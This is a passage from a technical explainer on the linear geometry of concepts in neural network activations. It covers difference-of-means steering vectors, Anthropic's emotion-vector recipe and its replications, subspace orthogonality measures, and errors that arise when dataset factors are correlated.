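Detection results fit this account, with one exception. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà et al., 2025) compared methods for detecting hallucinated answers from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. With the best single layer on the HaluEval benchmark, logistic regression was right 93% of the time, linear regression 92%, and LAT, a detection method based on principal components of differences, 77%.

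Beaglehole and colleagues then applied the directions learned from question answering to hallucinations in general. LAT reached 80%, linear regression 79% and logistic regression 71%. The classifiers fit the data more flexibly, so they may have picked up details specific to question answering.

### Agreement between pairs and the number of examples

The difference of means always returns a vector, even when the individual differences have little in common. A simple check is to compute the cosine between each difference and the mean difference. In the example with answer letters, every cosine is 2/√13, or 0.55. If the letter effect were 1 instead of 3, every cosine would be 2/√5, or 0.89.

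Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied this measure on 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. Steering Llama 2 7B Chat was more reliable for behaviours whose differences agreed more closely, and for behaviours whose positive and negative activations were better separated along the difference of means. An analyst can compute both measures before any steering experiment.

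Braun also built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well, so successful steering is weak evidence that a vector is *the* direction of a concept.

Disagreement between pairs also determines how many examples an estimate needs. If the differences vary around s with a total variance of T over all coordinates, the average of N independent differences has an expected squared error of T/N. When that error is spread over many dimensions, it is nearly orthogonal to s, and the cosine between the estimate and the true shift is about

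√(|s|² / (|s|² + T/N))

If the shift has a squared length of 4 and the total variance is 400, the cosine between the estimated and true directions is 0.29 with nine examples, 0.58 with fifty, and 0.96 with 1,200. Comparing directions estimated separately from two halves of the data reveals this kind of error even when the true shift is unknown.

### The emotion-vector recipe

Anthropic's study of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in April 2026, extends the difference of means from two classes to 171. Sofroniew and colleagues proceeded as follows:

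1. **Write labelled text.** Claude wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion word, or 205,200 in total. The researchers read ten stories for each of thirty emotions to check that the intended emotion was present.
2. **Collect activations.** They recorded the residual stream at every layer and averaged over each story's tokens, starting from the 50th, by which point the emotion should be apparent. This also leaves out the first token and its extreme activation.
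3. **Average by emotion.** The mean over an emotion's 1,200 stories gives one vector μₑ for each emotion e.
4. **Subtract the mean across emotions.** The result is vₑ = μₑ − μ, where μ is the average of the 171 emotion means.
5. **Find neutral components.** PCA on neutral transcripts gave the leading components u₁ to uₖ that together explain 50% of the variance.
6. **Project them out.** The final vector is vₑ − (u₁·vₑ)u₁ − … − (uₖ·vₑ)uₖ.

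Most of their results use a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The fourth step is still a difference of means. Subtracting the average of the other 170 emotions from the mean for one emotion gives 171/170 times vₑ, which points in the same direction as vₑ.

### Negative cosines forced by centring

Centred vectors add up to zero, and this forces some of them to point away from each other. Take K centred vectors, all of length L. Since their sum is zero, so is its squared length:

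0 = |v₁ + … + v_K|² = KL² + K(K − 1)L² × average cosine

The average cosine between two different vectors is therefore −1/(K − 1):

| Number of concepts | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| 2 | −1 |
| 6 | −0.2 |
| 8 | −0.14 |
| 171 | −0.006 |

With two concepts, the centred vectors are exact opposites whatever the concepts are. With six emotions, centring produces an average cosine of −0.2, so a cosine of −0.2 between fear and joy wouldn't show that the network represents them as opposites. With 171 emotions the effect is negligible, and a clearly negative cosine reflects the activations rather than the centring. When the vectors differ in length, their average dot product is still negative, but their average cosine no longer follows the formula exactly.

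### What projecting out neutral components does

Suppose an analyst removes one principal component from an emotion vector, and the cosine between the two is 0.5. This removes 0.5² = 25% of the vector's squared length, so the remaining vector has √0.75, or 87%, of the original length and points 30 degrees away from the original direction. With a cosine of 0.9, only 44% of the length would remain. If the analyst removes several components, the fraction of squared length removed is the sum of their squared cosines with the vector.

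A modest change to the vector can have a large effect on the scores it gives. If P is the matrix that projects onto the neutral components, then

(v − Pv)·h = v·(h − Ph)

Cleaning the vector gives the same scores as removing the neutral components from every activation. Suppose v has length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 with a single removed component, and activations have a standard deviation of 50 along that component and 1 in every other direction. The component alone gives the raw scores a standard deviation of 25. After cleaning, the standard deviation is about 0.9, although the vector keeps 87% of its length. This fits what Sofroniew and colleagues observed, that cleaning reduced fluctuations from token to token.

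The step resembles all-but-the-top, except that the components come from separate, neutral text, so differences between emotions cannot create a component by themselves. It can still remove emotional content, because a trait such as politeness could vary between neutral conversations and also distinguish calm from anger.

### Raw and cleaned vectors compared

Two replications report results for both versions of the vectors. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* extracted eight emotion vectors from 7,417 labelled texts in two small Qwen2.5 models. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) followed Anthropic's recipe closely in Gemma-2-27b, a model without assistant training. It used 500 neutral dialogues and 205,200 new stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

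| Model | Measure | Raw | Cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | detecting emotions (AUROC) | 0.616 | 0.883 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | detecting emotions (AUROC) | 0.611 | 0.891 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | classifying tweets by sentiment | 88.7% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | classifying tweets by sentiment | 90.7% | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | steering response on tweets | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | steering response on tweets | 0.28 | 1.21 |
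| Gemma-2-27b | correlation with human valence ratings | 0.681 | 0.720 |
| Gemma-2-27b | correlation with human arousal ratings | 0.619 | 0.668 |

AUROC is the probability that a text with the emotion scores higher than a text without it, so random guessing gives 0.5. The steering response measures how far a vector shifts the model's preference between the answers "positive" and "negative", on a logarithmic scale. The steering vector is the average of the four positive emotions minus the average of the four negative ones, scaled to 5% of each activation's length. Valence is how pleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how activated or intense it is. The Gemma correlations compare ratings of 45 emotions with the first two principal components of the emotion vectors.

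Cleaning greatly affected emotion detection in the Qwen models, most likely because of one dominant component. At the layers chosen for the main experiments, the first neutral component explained 99.7% of the variance in the smaller model and 99.1% in the larger one. The 50% threshold therefore removed only that component, and any threshold between 30% and 70% would have done the same.

Extreme tokens can produce a first component of this size, as Delisle and Tan found in Qwen3-8B. The cleaning step in the smaller Qwen models may therefore have corrected for massive activations rather than removed anything about the content of neutral text. Filtering out extreme tokens before computing the vectors would test this.

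A dominant component would also account for the steering results. All the steering vectors had the same relative length, so any part of a raw vector that lay along an irrelevant component was wasted. The cosine between the steering vector and the direction separating positive from negative tweets supports this explanation, rising from 0.08 to 0.72 after cleaning in the smaller model. If that direction had no part along the removed component, cleaning must have left the raw steering vector with only about 11% of its length.

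Yet cleaning the vectors slightly lowered the accuracy of sentiment classification. The classifier received eight scores per text, one for each emotion. With the raw vectors, each score contained some multiple of the same fluctuation, so the classifier could cancel it with suitable weights. Cleaning the vectors first would then help little.

In Gemma-2-27b, cleaning removed 18% of the raw vectors' variance, and the correlations rose by only 0.04 and 0.05. With just 45 emotions, the 95% interval for the valence correlation runs from 0.54 to 0.85, so these gains are weak evidence for cleaning. Hollowell also applied the recipe to the model's token embeddings, where cleaning raised the valence correlation from 0.38 to 0.48 but lowered the arousal correlation from 0.28 to 0.18.

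The benefit seems to depend on whether a single component dominates the neutral text, which is easy to check from the first neutral component's share of the variance. Reporting results for the vectors with and without this step shows whether it mattered.

### Comparisons with chance

Other results show that cleaned vectors work better than guessing or random directions, which is a separate question from whether cleaning improved them.

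*Reading Between The Lines* (2026) built directions for 23 emotions and projected out principal components computed from 250 neutral stories. On 40 held-out stories per emotion, the correct emotion had an average rank of 3.9, compared with 12 by chance. The paper presents this as an improvement "after denoising", but its baseline is chance rather than the raw vectors, which might have done equally well.

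*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* compared its emotion scores with scores from seven random dimensions. The random dimensions classified 53% to 54% of tweets correctly, far fewer than either the raw or the cleaned vectors did. For Gemma-2-27b, Hollowell also shuffled the human ratings 5,000 times, and no shuffle produced a correlation as high as those with the unshuffled ratings.

*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the recipe to six emotions in three models that accept both text and images. The researchers added cleaned vectors to the activations for pictures of faces. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this multiplied the probability of the matching emotion word by about 140 on average (a rise of 4.96 in its natural logarithm) and made the other five emotion words less likely. Random vectors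 of the same length had almost no effect.

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B with nine stories per emotion and 40 neutral stories. The first principal component of the emotion vectors correlated with human valence ratings at up to 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma. The figure for Claude was 0.81.

These are the highest values from 31 layers of Apertus and 40 layers of Gemma, so they overstate what an analyst would find at a layer chosen in advance. The choice of layer matters a great deal in Gemma-4-E4B. When Apertus wrote the stories, Gemma-4-E4B's correlation reached 0.79 and then fell to nearly zero by layer 18.

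van der Ben and colleagues also describe a slightly different procedure, in which they project the neutral components out of the emotion averages without first subtracting the mean across emotions. This doesn't affect their correlations, because PCA subtracts the mean later and the order of the two operations makes no difference. It would affect cosines and steering. Standard PCA on neutral text finds directions of variation around the mean, so projecting them out can leave much of the offset that all the emotion averages share.

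### What the vectors still contain

Sofroniew and colleagues say that their vectors probably still reflect some peculiarities of the stories. Projecting a vector onto the vocabulary is one way to look for these. In Claude, the vector for "desperate" promotes tokens such as "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt". Hollowell's results for Gemma-2-27b are noisier. The vector for "guilty" promotes "guilt" most strongly, then fragments of unrelated words in several languages.

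Such lists depend on whether the model's final normalisation step is applied to the vector first. Before a model turns its final activation into token scores, it normalises the activation and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. In Gemma-2-27b, some of these weights exceed 80. When Hollowell applied this step to the emotion vectors, "guilt" dropped out of the top five tokens for "guilty". An emotion vector is a difference between averages and lacks the large shared offset of a real activation, so the weights amplified directions unrelated to the emotion. Projecting the vector directly onto the vocabulary, without this step, gave more meaningful lists.

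Some of the structure comes from the words in the stories. When Hollowell averaged the token embeddings of each story without running any layer of the model, the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.99 at layer 31. The valence correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.72 between the embeddings and layer 31. The arousal correlation depended more on the network's computation, rising from 0.18 to 0.67. A vector's similarity to its neighbours is therefore not enough to show that the network has inferred an emotion from the situation in a story.

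The tokens where a vector is most active can also be misleading. Hollowell found that at least 52% of the vectors peaked on tokens that don't express a concept. Even in documents that contained the emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 6% of the time. This isn't necessarily a flaw in the vectors, since earlier work that Hollowell cites found that information about sentiment collected at punctuation marks and names. But an analyst should read the surrounding passage as well as the highest-scoring token.

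The source of the examples also has a large effect. Van der Ben and colleagues ran both of their models, Gemma and Apertus, on stories written by each. The correlation with arousal ratings reached 0.41 to 0.45 with Gemma's stories, but never exceeded 0.21 in either model with Apertus's stories.

Xing and colleagues found an even larger difference between emotion vectors extracted from text and from images. Within a single model, the story and picture vectors for the same emotion had cosine similarities of only 0.15 to 0.31, but adding either one to the activations for faces had similar effects.

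These two results are compatible if each vector combines a shared emotion direction with a part specific to its source. Suppose the shared part accounts for 20% of the squared length of both vectors, and the source-specific parts are orthogonal to it and to each other. The cosine between the vectors is then 0.2. Each vector has √0.2, or 45%, of its length along the shared direction, so the two would steer equally well if only that direction affected the output. Scaling the vectors to equal length and averaging them would raise the shared part to 58% of the length, because averaging shrinks the source-specific parts but not the shared part. Combining several sources therefore gives a better estimate of the concept than adding more examples from one source, because that source's peculiarities would remain in the average.

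## Measuring whether a network keeps factors orthogonal

A cosine is enough to compare two concepts that each have one direction. But a factor with many values, such as position or emotion, usually varies along several directions, so comparing two factors means comparing two subspaces.

### Principal angles, overlap and shared dimensions

The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions orthogonal to the first pair, and so on until the smaller subspace has no directions left.

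To compute the angles, we choose orthogonal unit vectors that span each subspace and take all the dot products between the two sets. The singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of the resulting matrix are the cosines of the principal angles. In four dimensions, for example, let subspace A be all vectors of the form (x, y, 0, 0), and let (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) span subspace B. The cosines are 0.6 and 0, so the principal angles are 53 and 90 degrees.

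The normalised subspace overlap is the average of the squared cosines:

overlap = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / k

Here k is the dimension of the smaller subspace, so the overlap in the example is 0.36/2 = 0.18. The overlap is 0 when the subspaces are orthogonal and 1 when the smaller one lies inside the larger. Because it is an average, it can be low even when the subspaces share a direction. Two ten-dimensional subspaces that share one direction and are otherwise orthogonal have an overlap of 0.1. The largest cosine is therefore worth reporting too.

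Another test compares the sum of the subspaces' dimensions with the dimension of the space they span together. If two planes together span only three dimensions, they must share a line. The dimensions always add up when the subspaces are orthogonal, but they also add up for two lines 30 degrees apart, whose cosine is 0.87, so the test can't establish orthogonality.

Real activations vary at least slightly in every direction, so researchers usually count the components needed to reach 95% of the variance. By this measure, two lines with equal variance count as one dimension only when they are less than about 26 degrees apart.

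### Chance levels

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, so a small cosine isn't evidence that a network separates two factors. The squares of a unit vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so they average 1/d. If we rotate the axes so that the first lies along one vector, that vector's cosine with a random direction is the random direction's first coordinate, which typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions, this is 1/64, or about 0.016.

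By the same argument, a random direction has on average k/d of its squared length inside a given k-dimensional subspace. This fraction is the chance level used earlier to compare resampled components. For two planes in 4,096 dimensions, it is 0.05%. If the subspaces differ in size, k is the dimension of the larger one.

Cosines far above the typical size are rare. Garg and colleagues use a standard bound, under which the cosine of two random directions in d dimensions exceeds μ in absolute value with probability at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2). For a cosine of 0.1 in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is about 3 in a billion. A cosine of 0.1 is well above chance but small in practice, since projecting out one direction would remove only 1% of the other's squared length.

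These chance levels assume that all directions are equally likely. If activations varied equally in 50 dimensions and not at all in the others, the typical cosine between random directions of variation would be 1/√50, or 0.14. Shuffling the labels and recomputing the directions gives a more realistic baseline, and so does repeating the analysis on a network with random weights.

Errors in the estimated directions usually pull cosines towards zero. In the earlier case, with fifty examples per direction, a true cosine of 0.5 would be measured as about 0.17.

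### Angles depend on the inner product

An inner product is a rule that turns two vectors into a number and thereby defines lengths and angles. The dot product is the usual choice, but not the only one. Suppose we multiply every activation by an invertible matrix D and undo this in the weights that read the activations. The dot product of two transformed vectors is

(Du)·(Dv) = uᵀ(DᵀD)v

so the new angles are the ones that a different inner product, with DᵀD in the middle, would have given for the old vectors.

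In the first four-sentence example, the emotion effect (1.5, 1.5) and the language effect (0.5, −0.5) are orthogonal. Doubling the second coordinate turns them into (1.5, 3) and (0.5, −1), and the cosine between them becomes −0.6. If the network also halves the weights that multiply that coordinate, its output stays the same.

In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) transformed the hidden activations of two small image classifiers and compensated in the final layer, which left every prediction unchanged. The cosines between pairs of activations still changed by 0.13 on average in one network and 0.05 in the other, and an image typically kept only about eight of its ten nearest neighbours. Cain chose the transformations by hand, so the experiment shows that cosines can change but doesn't measure how far off they are in an ordinary network.

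Transformers have less of this freedom because their normalisation layers divide by the Euclidean length of an activation, so the weights cannot exactly undo a transformation that changes lengths unevenly. In models with RMSNorm, the weights can undo rotations, but rotations preserve cosines. The dot product is therefore somewhat meaningful in the residual stream, although later layers may still respond much more strongly to some directions than to others.

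One alternative is to whiten the activations first, transforming them so that the variance is 1 in every direction. But the topic and language effects in the earlier example were 63 degrees apart, and whitening puts them at exactly 90 degrees if we leave out the residual. The same happens for any uncorrelated factors whose effects together account for all the variance, as long as no effect direction is a combination of the others. Orthogonality after whitening can therefore be a property of the dataset alone.

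The cosines between feature directions also don't determine whether a network can read the features separately, as the "cat" and "happy" example showed. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case by adding one long vector to every feature's direction and another, nearly orthogonal to the first, to every probe. If the added vectors are three times as long as the originals, the feature directions have cosines of about 0.9 with each other, but the probes can still read every feature accurately given enough dimensions.

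This arrangement needs long vectors. Garg and colleagues prove that if all directions and probes have lengths close to 1 and the probes read the features nearly exactly, different features must have nearly orthogonal directions. Pressure to keep weights small is therefore one reason to expect orthogonality.

### Five independent factors

*Transformers learn factored representations* (February 2026) provides the most direct evidence that transformers can learn orthogonal factors. The researchers generated the training data from five hidden processes, so they knew the factors in advance. Three of the processes emit one of three symbols at each step, and the other two emit one of four. Each of the 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations of symbols is a single token. The transformer receives only the token's number, which doesn't reveal that there are five factors.

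To predict the next token well, the network has to estimate the current state of each process. For a process with three hidden states, the estimate is three probabilities, which add up to 1 and so vary in two dimensions. The four-symbol processes have a different kind of state, but it also varies in two dimensions. Separate estimates for all five factors need 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. A joint code instead has a number for every combination of states and needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions.

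When the processes are independent, both codes contain the same information, because multiplying the separate probabilities gives the probability of any combination. The number of dimensions distinguishes the codes, but a linear probe can't, because each factor's probabilities are sums of joint probabilities.

The main model had four layers and a residual stream of 120 dimensions. About 100 components were needed to explain 95% of the variance in its final activations before training, and 11 after. At the same threshold, the predicted number is 10 for separate factors and 135 for the joint code, which has 242 dimensions, some with little variance. A 120-dimensional model cannot fit 135 components, but larger models, with up to 480 dimensions, also used far fewer dimensions than the joint code needs.

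A low total doesn't establish that the factors are orthogonal, because five planes can fill ten dimensions at many different angles. The researchers therefore located each factor's subspace with a vary-one procedure:

1. Fix the symbol sequences of four factors.
2. Run the network on many sequences in which only the remaining factor varies.
3. Subtract the mean activation of this set, which removes the contribution of the fixed factors.
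4. Repeat with other fixed sequences, pool the centred activations and run PCA. The leading components span the factor's subspace.

The procedure also tests whether the effects are additive. If one factor's effect depended on the others, its directions would change whenever the fixed sequences changed, and the pooled activations would fill more than two dimensions. The first two components explained most of the variance for every factor.

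At 95% of the variance, the dimensions of the five subspaces summed to 14, while their union had 12. The four-symbol factors needed four components each, which gives the total of 14 if the other factors needed two each.

The extra dimensions may hold the identity of the current token. Three of the factors have three symbols each, which vary in two dimensions, and the other two have four symbols each, which vary in three. Storing which symbol each factor emitted therefore takes 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 dimensions. The trained token embeddings had about 12 non-negligible singular values.

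Pairwise overlaps give better evidence about angles. The factor subspaces overlapped substantially in untrained networks. During training, the overlap fell markedly for all ten pairs of factors, but only between their first two components. The researchers call the result approximate orthogonality, which fits both the overlaps and the gap between 14 and 12.

### Dependent factors and noisy tokens

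In a second experiment, the processes formed a chain in which the symbols emitted by earlier processes changed how later ones behaved. Their states were therefore correlated across the data, but a network that had seen the tokens could still track each one separately without losing information. The activations again compressed to about 10 dimensions, and linear regression recovered the state of every process.

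The evidence for orthogonality is weaker for the chain. The vary-one procedure doesn't work there, because changing one process also changes how the later ones behave. The researchers describe another way to find the subspaces, using regression weights, but report no pairwise overlaps for this experiment. They also note that regression can be accurate even when subspaces overlap. The results therefore support a compact code for correlated factors but don't show that the code is orthogonal.

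A third experiment added noise so that separate estimates of the five processes' states were no longer enough. It replaced each token with a random one, with a probability that ranged from 0 to 50% across runs. A true token carries information about all five processes and a random token about none, but nothing in the input marks which tokens are random. This makes the five states statistically dependent given the tokens seen so far, and only a joint code can represent that dependence fully.

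At every noise level, the networks first compressed to about 10 dimensions, within hundreds of training steps. They stayed near 10 with up to 5% noise, but with 10% or more they gradually expanded and predicted better as a result. Even the noisiest runs still ended up closer to the separate code than to the joint one.

The researchers interpret this as a built-in preference for separate factors. A simpler explanation is that separate estimates account for most of what is predictable, so training finds them first. The researchers also measured only the number of dimensions in these runs, not the angles between factors.

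All these networks were small. The researchers knew the factors and could hold them fixed, which nobody can do with a factor like "anger" in ordinary text. The networks also had far more dimensions than they needed, so there was little pressure to make unrelated factors share directions.

### Correlated words share directions

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied the opposite situation, with many correlated features and too few dimensions. They divided WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into short passages and recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. It gives each word i a vector wᵢ with m coordinates, adds up the vectors of the words present, and reconstructs word i as

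x̂ᵢ = |wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ

where xᵢ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent, the sum runs over all other words, and bᵢ is a constant. The sum is the interference from other words. If the words were unrelated, it would be noise, and orthogonal vectors would remove it. But "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, so some interference between them improves the reconstruction.

A linear autoencoder handles this as PCA does. Its reconstructions must lie in an m-dimensional subspace, apart from a constant offset that accounts for the mean. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best choice is the subspace spanned by the first m principal components. The dot products wᵢ·wⱼ then form the matrix that projects onto this subspace. They don't determine the individual components, because rotating all the vectors wᵢ together leaves every dot product unchanged.

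For example, suppose two words have equal variance, are positively correlated, and must be stored in one dimension. The first principal component is (1, 1)/√2, so both words get the same vector and every dot product is 0.5. Ignoring the mean, if both words are present, each is reconstructed as 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If only one is present, both are reconstructed as 0.5. Sharing a direction therefore causes little error as long as the words usually appear together.

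The months form a circle for the same reason. January appears with February and December more often than with August. If the covariance between two months depended only on how far apart they are in the year, the leading components would be a sine and a cosine wave, placing the months 30 degrees apart around a circle. PCA on the word data gives roughly this circle, and the month vectors of an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions form roughly the same one.

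### When the nonlinear autoencoder departs from PCA

The autoencoder with the circle of months was nonlinear because it applied a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to each reconstruction. With a ReLU, two words that rarely occur together can also point in opposite directions along one line. When one is present, the other gets a negative value, which the ReLU turns into zero.

Prieto and colleagues observed the change from one arrangement to the other in artificial data with 12 months. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU autoencoder reproduced the circle, as a linear one would. With six to ten, it arranged the months in opposite pairs. With 12, each month had its own direction, orthogonal to the others.

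In the Wikipedia data, related words formed clear clusters in an autoencoder with 200 dimensions, but the clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions. Clear clusters reappeared when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Using a ReLU to suppress interference requires a vector of length about 1 for each word, so the total squared length for 10,000 words is about 10,000. Projecting onto m principal components requires a total squared length of only m.

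Both arrangements can coexist in one network. Frequent words tend to get more room, and the months became orthogonal at a smaller size than the Roman numerals did. The word "Beatles" could hardly be reconstructed on its own, but related words improved its reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained it. When related words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative constant suppressed most false positives.

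But a circle or a map doesn't always come from correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to predict whether one American city lies north, south, east or west of another, using data in which no cities were correlated. Its city vectors still contained a map, because coordinates are useful for the task.

In the main experiments, a network only has to reconstruct lists of words. A small transformer trained to identify which words had already appeared in a text also developed clusters and a circle of months, but this task is still much simpler than ordinary language modelling.

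### Overlapping concepts in language models

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, found similar overlaps in Llama and Qwen models. They built 32 directions, such as soft to hard and ugly to beautiful, by averaging the differences between ten pairs of antonyms for each. They compared these directions with a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on the same scales. When the ratings on two scales were correlated, the cosine between their directions tended to be high.

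The first three principal components of the 32 directions explained more than 45% of their variance in Llama 3.2 3B and more than 33% in Llama 3.1 70B. They would explain about 9% if the directions were orthogonal and equal in length.

The cosines also predicted the side effects of steering. Kozlowski and Boutyline added the direction for one scale to a word's activations, then asked the model to place the word on another scale. Moving "piano" towards "beautiful", for instance, should also make the model more likely to call it soft. Across pairs of scales, this side effect increased with the cosine between their directions. Side effects were much smaller in the 70B model, but so was the effect on the intended scale. Ordinary cosines therefore carry some information about behaviour, even though they depend on the choice of inner product.

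The overlap could still come partly from the word lists. If the words for "beautiful" also tend to be words for "good", the difference of means for beauty will include some of the direction for goodness. Steering with that difference would then produce the observed side effects even if the network kept the two concepts orthogonal.

### When orthogonality is a reasonable assumption

The results of the hidden-process and word-list experiments are compatible. The hidden-process experiment gave a transformer 120 dimensions for factors that needed 10, while the word-list experiment compressed 10,000 correlated words into a few hundred dimensions. With enough dimensions, the artificial months also became orthogonal. Orthogonality is therefore most plausible when factors are unrelated and dimensions are plentiful.

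*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why features overlap. Unrelated features may overlap only because this saves space, while related features may overlap because the network represents their relationship. In the paper's example, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a line orthogonal to that plane, so values overlap within each game but the two games don't interfere with each other.

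The transformer trained on five hidden processes had a similar structure, with nearly orthogonal planes for the factors and similar predictions close together within each plane. Factors can therefore be orthogonal to each other even when the values of a single factor have large cosines between them.

Principal components are orthogonal by construction, so the angles between them are not evidence about whether the network keeps its factors orthogonal. Projecting out a nuisance factor is fairly safe if it is unrelated to the concept being studied. Position and topic appear to be unrelated in this way in GPT-2. Projection is riskier for related concepts, such as politeness and calm.

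No experiment here measures the angles between correlated factors in a network whose factors are known. The dependent chain experiment comes closest, and computing the overlaps between its regression subspaces would test orthogonality directly.

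## Errors that arise when factors are correlated

Even if a network keeps two factors at right angles, averages and principal components can mix them up when the factors are correlated in the dataset. In this invented example, a network reads 100 texts, and most of the happy ones are in English:

| Text | Count | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| happy, English | 40 | (1, 2) |
| happy, French | 10 | (1, −2) |
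| sad, English | 10 | (−1, 2) |
| sad, French | 40 | (−1, −2) |

Let a be +1 for happy texts and −1 for sad ones, and let b be +1 for English and −1 for French. Every activation is then exactly

activation = a(1, 0) + b(0, 2)

The emotion direction (1, 0) and the language direction (0, 2) are orthogonal, and there is no interaction or noise. The only problem is that the two factors are correlated in the dataset. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so their correlation is the average of ab, which is (80 − 20)/100 = 0.6.

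### Bias in the difference of means

The happy texts average (1, 1.2), because 40 of them have a second coordinate of 2 and only 10 have −2. The sad texts average (−1, −1.2), so the difference of means is (2, 2.4). But changing a text from sad to happy without changing its language moves its activation by only (2, 0). The cosine between the two vectors is 0.64, so the estimated direction is 50 degrees off.

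For any two factors with additive effects and two values each,

difference of means for a = s + (p₁ − p₀)t

Here s is the true shift for a, t is the true shift for b, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of texts with b = +1 among those with a = +1 and a = −1, respectively. In the example, 80% of the happy texts and 20% of the sad ones are in English, so p₁ − p₀ = 0.6 and the result is (2, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 4) = (2, 2.4).

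The bias depends on the length of t as well as on the imbalance. If a nuisance shifts activations ten times as far as the concept does, shares of 55% and 45% in the two classes are enough to rotate the estimate by 45 degrees. With 50 texts per class, chance often produces that much imbalance. A larger dataset reduces chance imbalance but not systematic imbalance. A million texts in the same proportions would still give (2, 2.4), and so would each half of them, so agreement between halves does not rule out this error.

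The language estimate is less distorted because language has the larger effect. Its difference of means is (1.2, 4), which is 17 degrees from the true direction. The cosine between the two estimates is 0.92, so an analyst could easily conclude that the network represents emotion and language in almost the same direction.

The biased emotion vector causes trouble in each of its usual applications:

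- **Detection.** The dot products with (2, 2.4) are 6.8 for happy English texts, −2.8 for happy French, 2.8 for sad English and −6.8 for sad French. With a threshold of zero, the vector classifies 80% of the texts correctly and gets all 20 of the unusual combinations wrong. A detector of English would do exactly the same.
- **Steering.** Adding the vector to a sad French text gives (1, 0.4). The emotion changes completely, and the language coordinate moves 60% of the way to English.
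- **Removal.** Projecting out the vector's direction removes 41% of the squared length of the true emotion direction and 59% of that of the language direction. It does more damage to language than to emotion.

### Variance shares and false interactions

Splitting the activations by both factors, with each effect computed from plain averages, gives:

| Text | Emotion effect | Language effect | Residual |
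|---|---|---|---|
| happy, English | (1, 1.2) | (0.6, 2) | (−0.6, −1.2) |
| happy, French | (1, 1.2) | (−0.6, −2) | (0.6, −1.2) |
| sad, English | (−1, −1.2) | (0.6, 2) | (−0.6, 1.2) |
| sad, French | (−1, −1.2) | (−0.6, −2) | (0.6, 1.2) |
| Share of variance | 48.8% | 87.2% | 36% |

The total variance is 1 + 4 = 5, of which emotion actually contributes 20% and language 80%. The estimated shares add up to 172%, instead of the 100% they would add up to in a balanced design. Each estimated effect includes part of the other, so the split counts that part twice, and the residual has to cancel the excess.

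All the texts in a cell have the same activation, so an analyst would attribute the whole residual to interaction and report that 36% of the variance depends on particular combinations of emotion and language, when none of it does.

The error is visible in the pattern of the residuals. In a balanced two-by-two table, a genuine interaction has the same residual for happy English and sad French texts, and the opposite residual for the other two cells. Here, the residuals for happy English and sad French texts are opposites. They equal −b(0.6, 0) − a(0, 1.2), which is a sum of two separate effects.

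### Order dependence

An analyst might instead remove one factor first and compute the other factor's effect from what remains. Subtracting the average happy or sad activation from each text's activation leaves nothing in the first coordinate. In the second, it leaves 0.8 for happy English texts, −3.2 for happy French, 3.2 for sad English and −0.8 for sad French. The variance of these values is 2.56, compared with 4 originally, so a subtraction meant to remove emotion also removed 36% of the variance due to language.

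The shares of variance now add up to 100%, but they depend on the order:

| Method | Emotion | Language | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| both effects from the original activations | 48.8% | 87.2% | 36.0% |
| emotion first | 48.8% | 32.8% | 18.4% |
| language first | 8.2% | 87.2% | 4.6% |
| true contributions | 20% | 80% | 0% |

When two factors are correlated, mean subtraction attributes the variance they appear to share to whichever factor is subtracted first. For example, emotion seems more important than language when it is subtracted first, but almost irrelevant when it is subtracted second. The factors' shares of the variance can therefore add up to 100% even if the individual shares are wrong.

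### Rotated principal components

PCA does not use the labels, but the correlation still affects it through the covariance matrix. The first coordinate has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 4. Their covariance is 0.6 × 1 × 2 = 1.2. The angle θ between the first component and the language direction satisfies

tan 2θ = 2 × 1.2 / (4 − 1) = 0.8

so θ is 19 degrees. The first component is about (0.33, 0.94) and explains 88% of the variance. The second is (0.94, −0.33), also 19 degrees from the emotion direction.

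The true directions are orthogonal, as PCA requires, but PCA still misses them because scores on different principal components are always uncorrelated. Emotion and language have a correlation of 0.6, so no pair of components could match both.

On the second component, happy French texts score 1.61 and sad English texts score −1.61, while the 80 texts with common combinations score 0.28 or −0.28. An analyst who read the texts at the two ends would see only the rare combinations, and might invent a concept to explain what they have in common.

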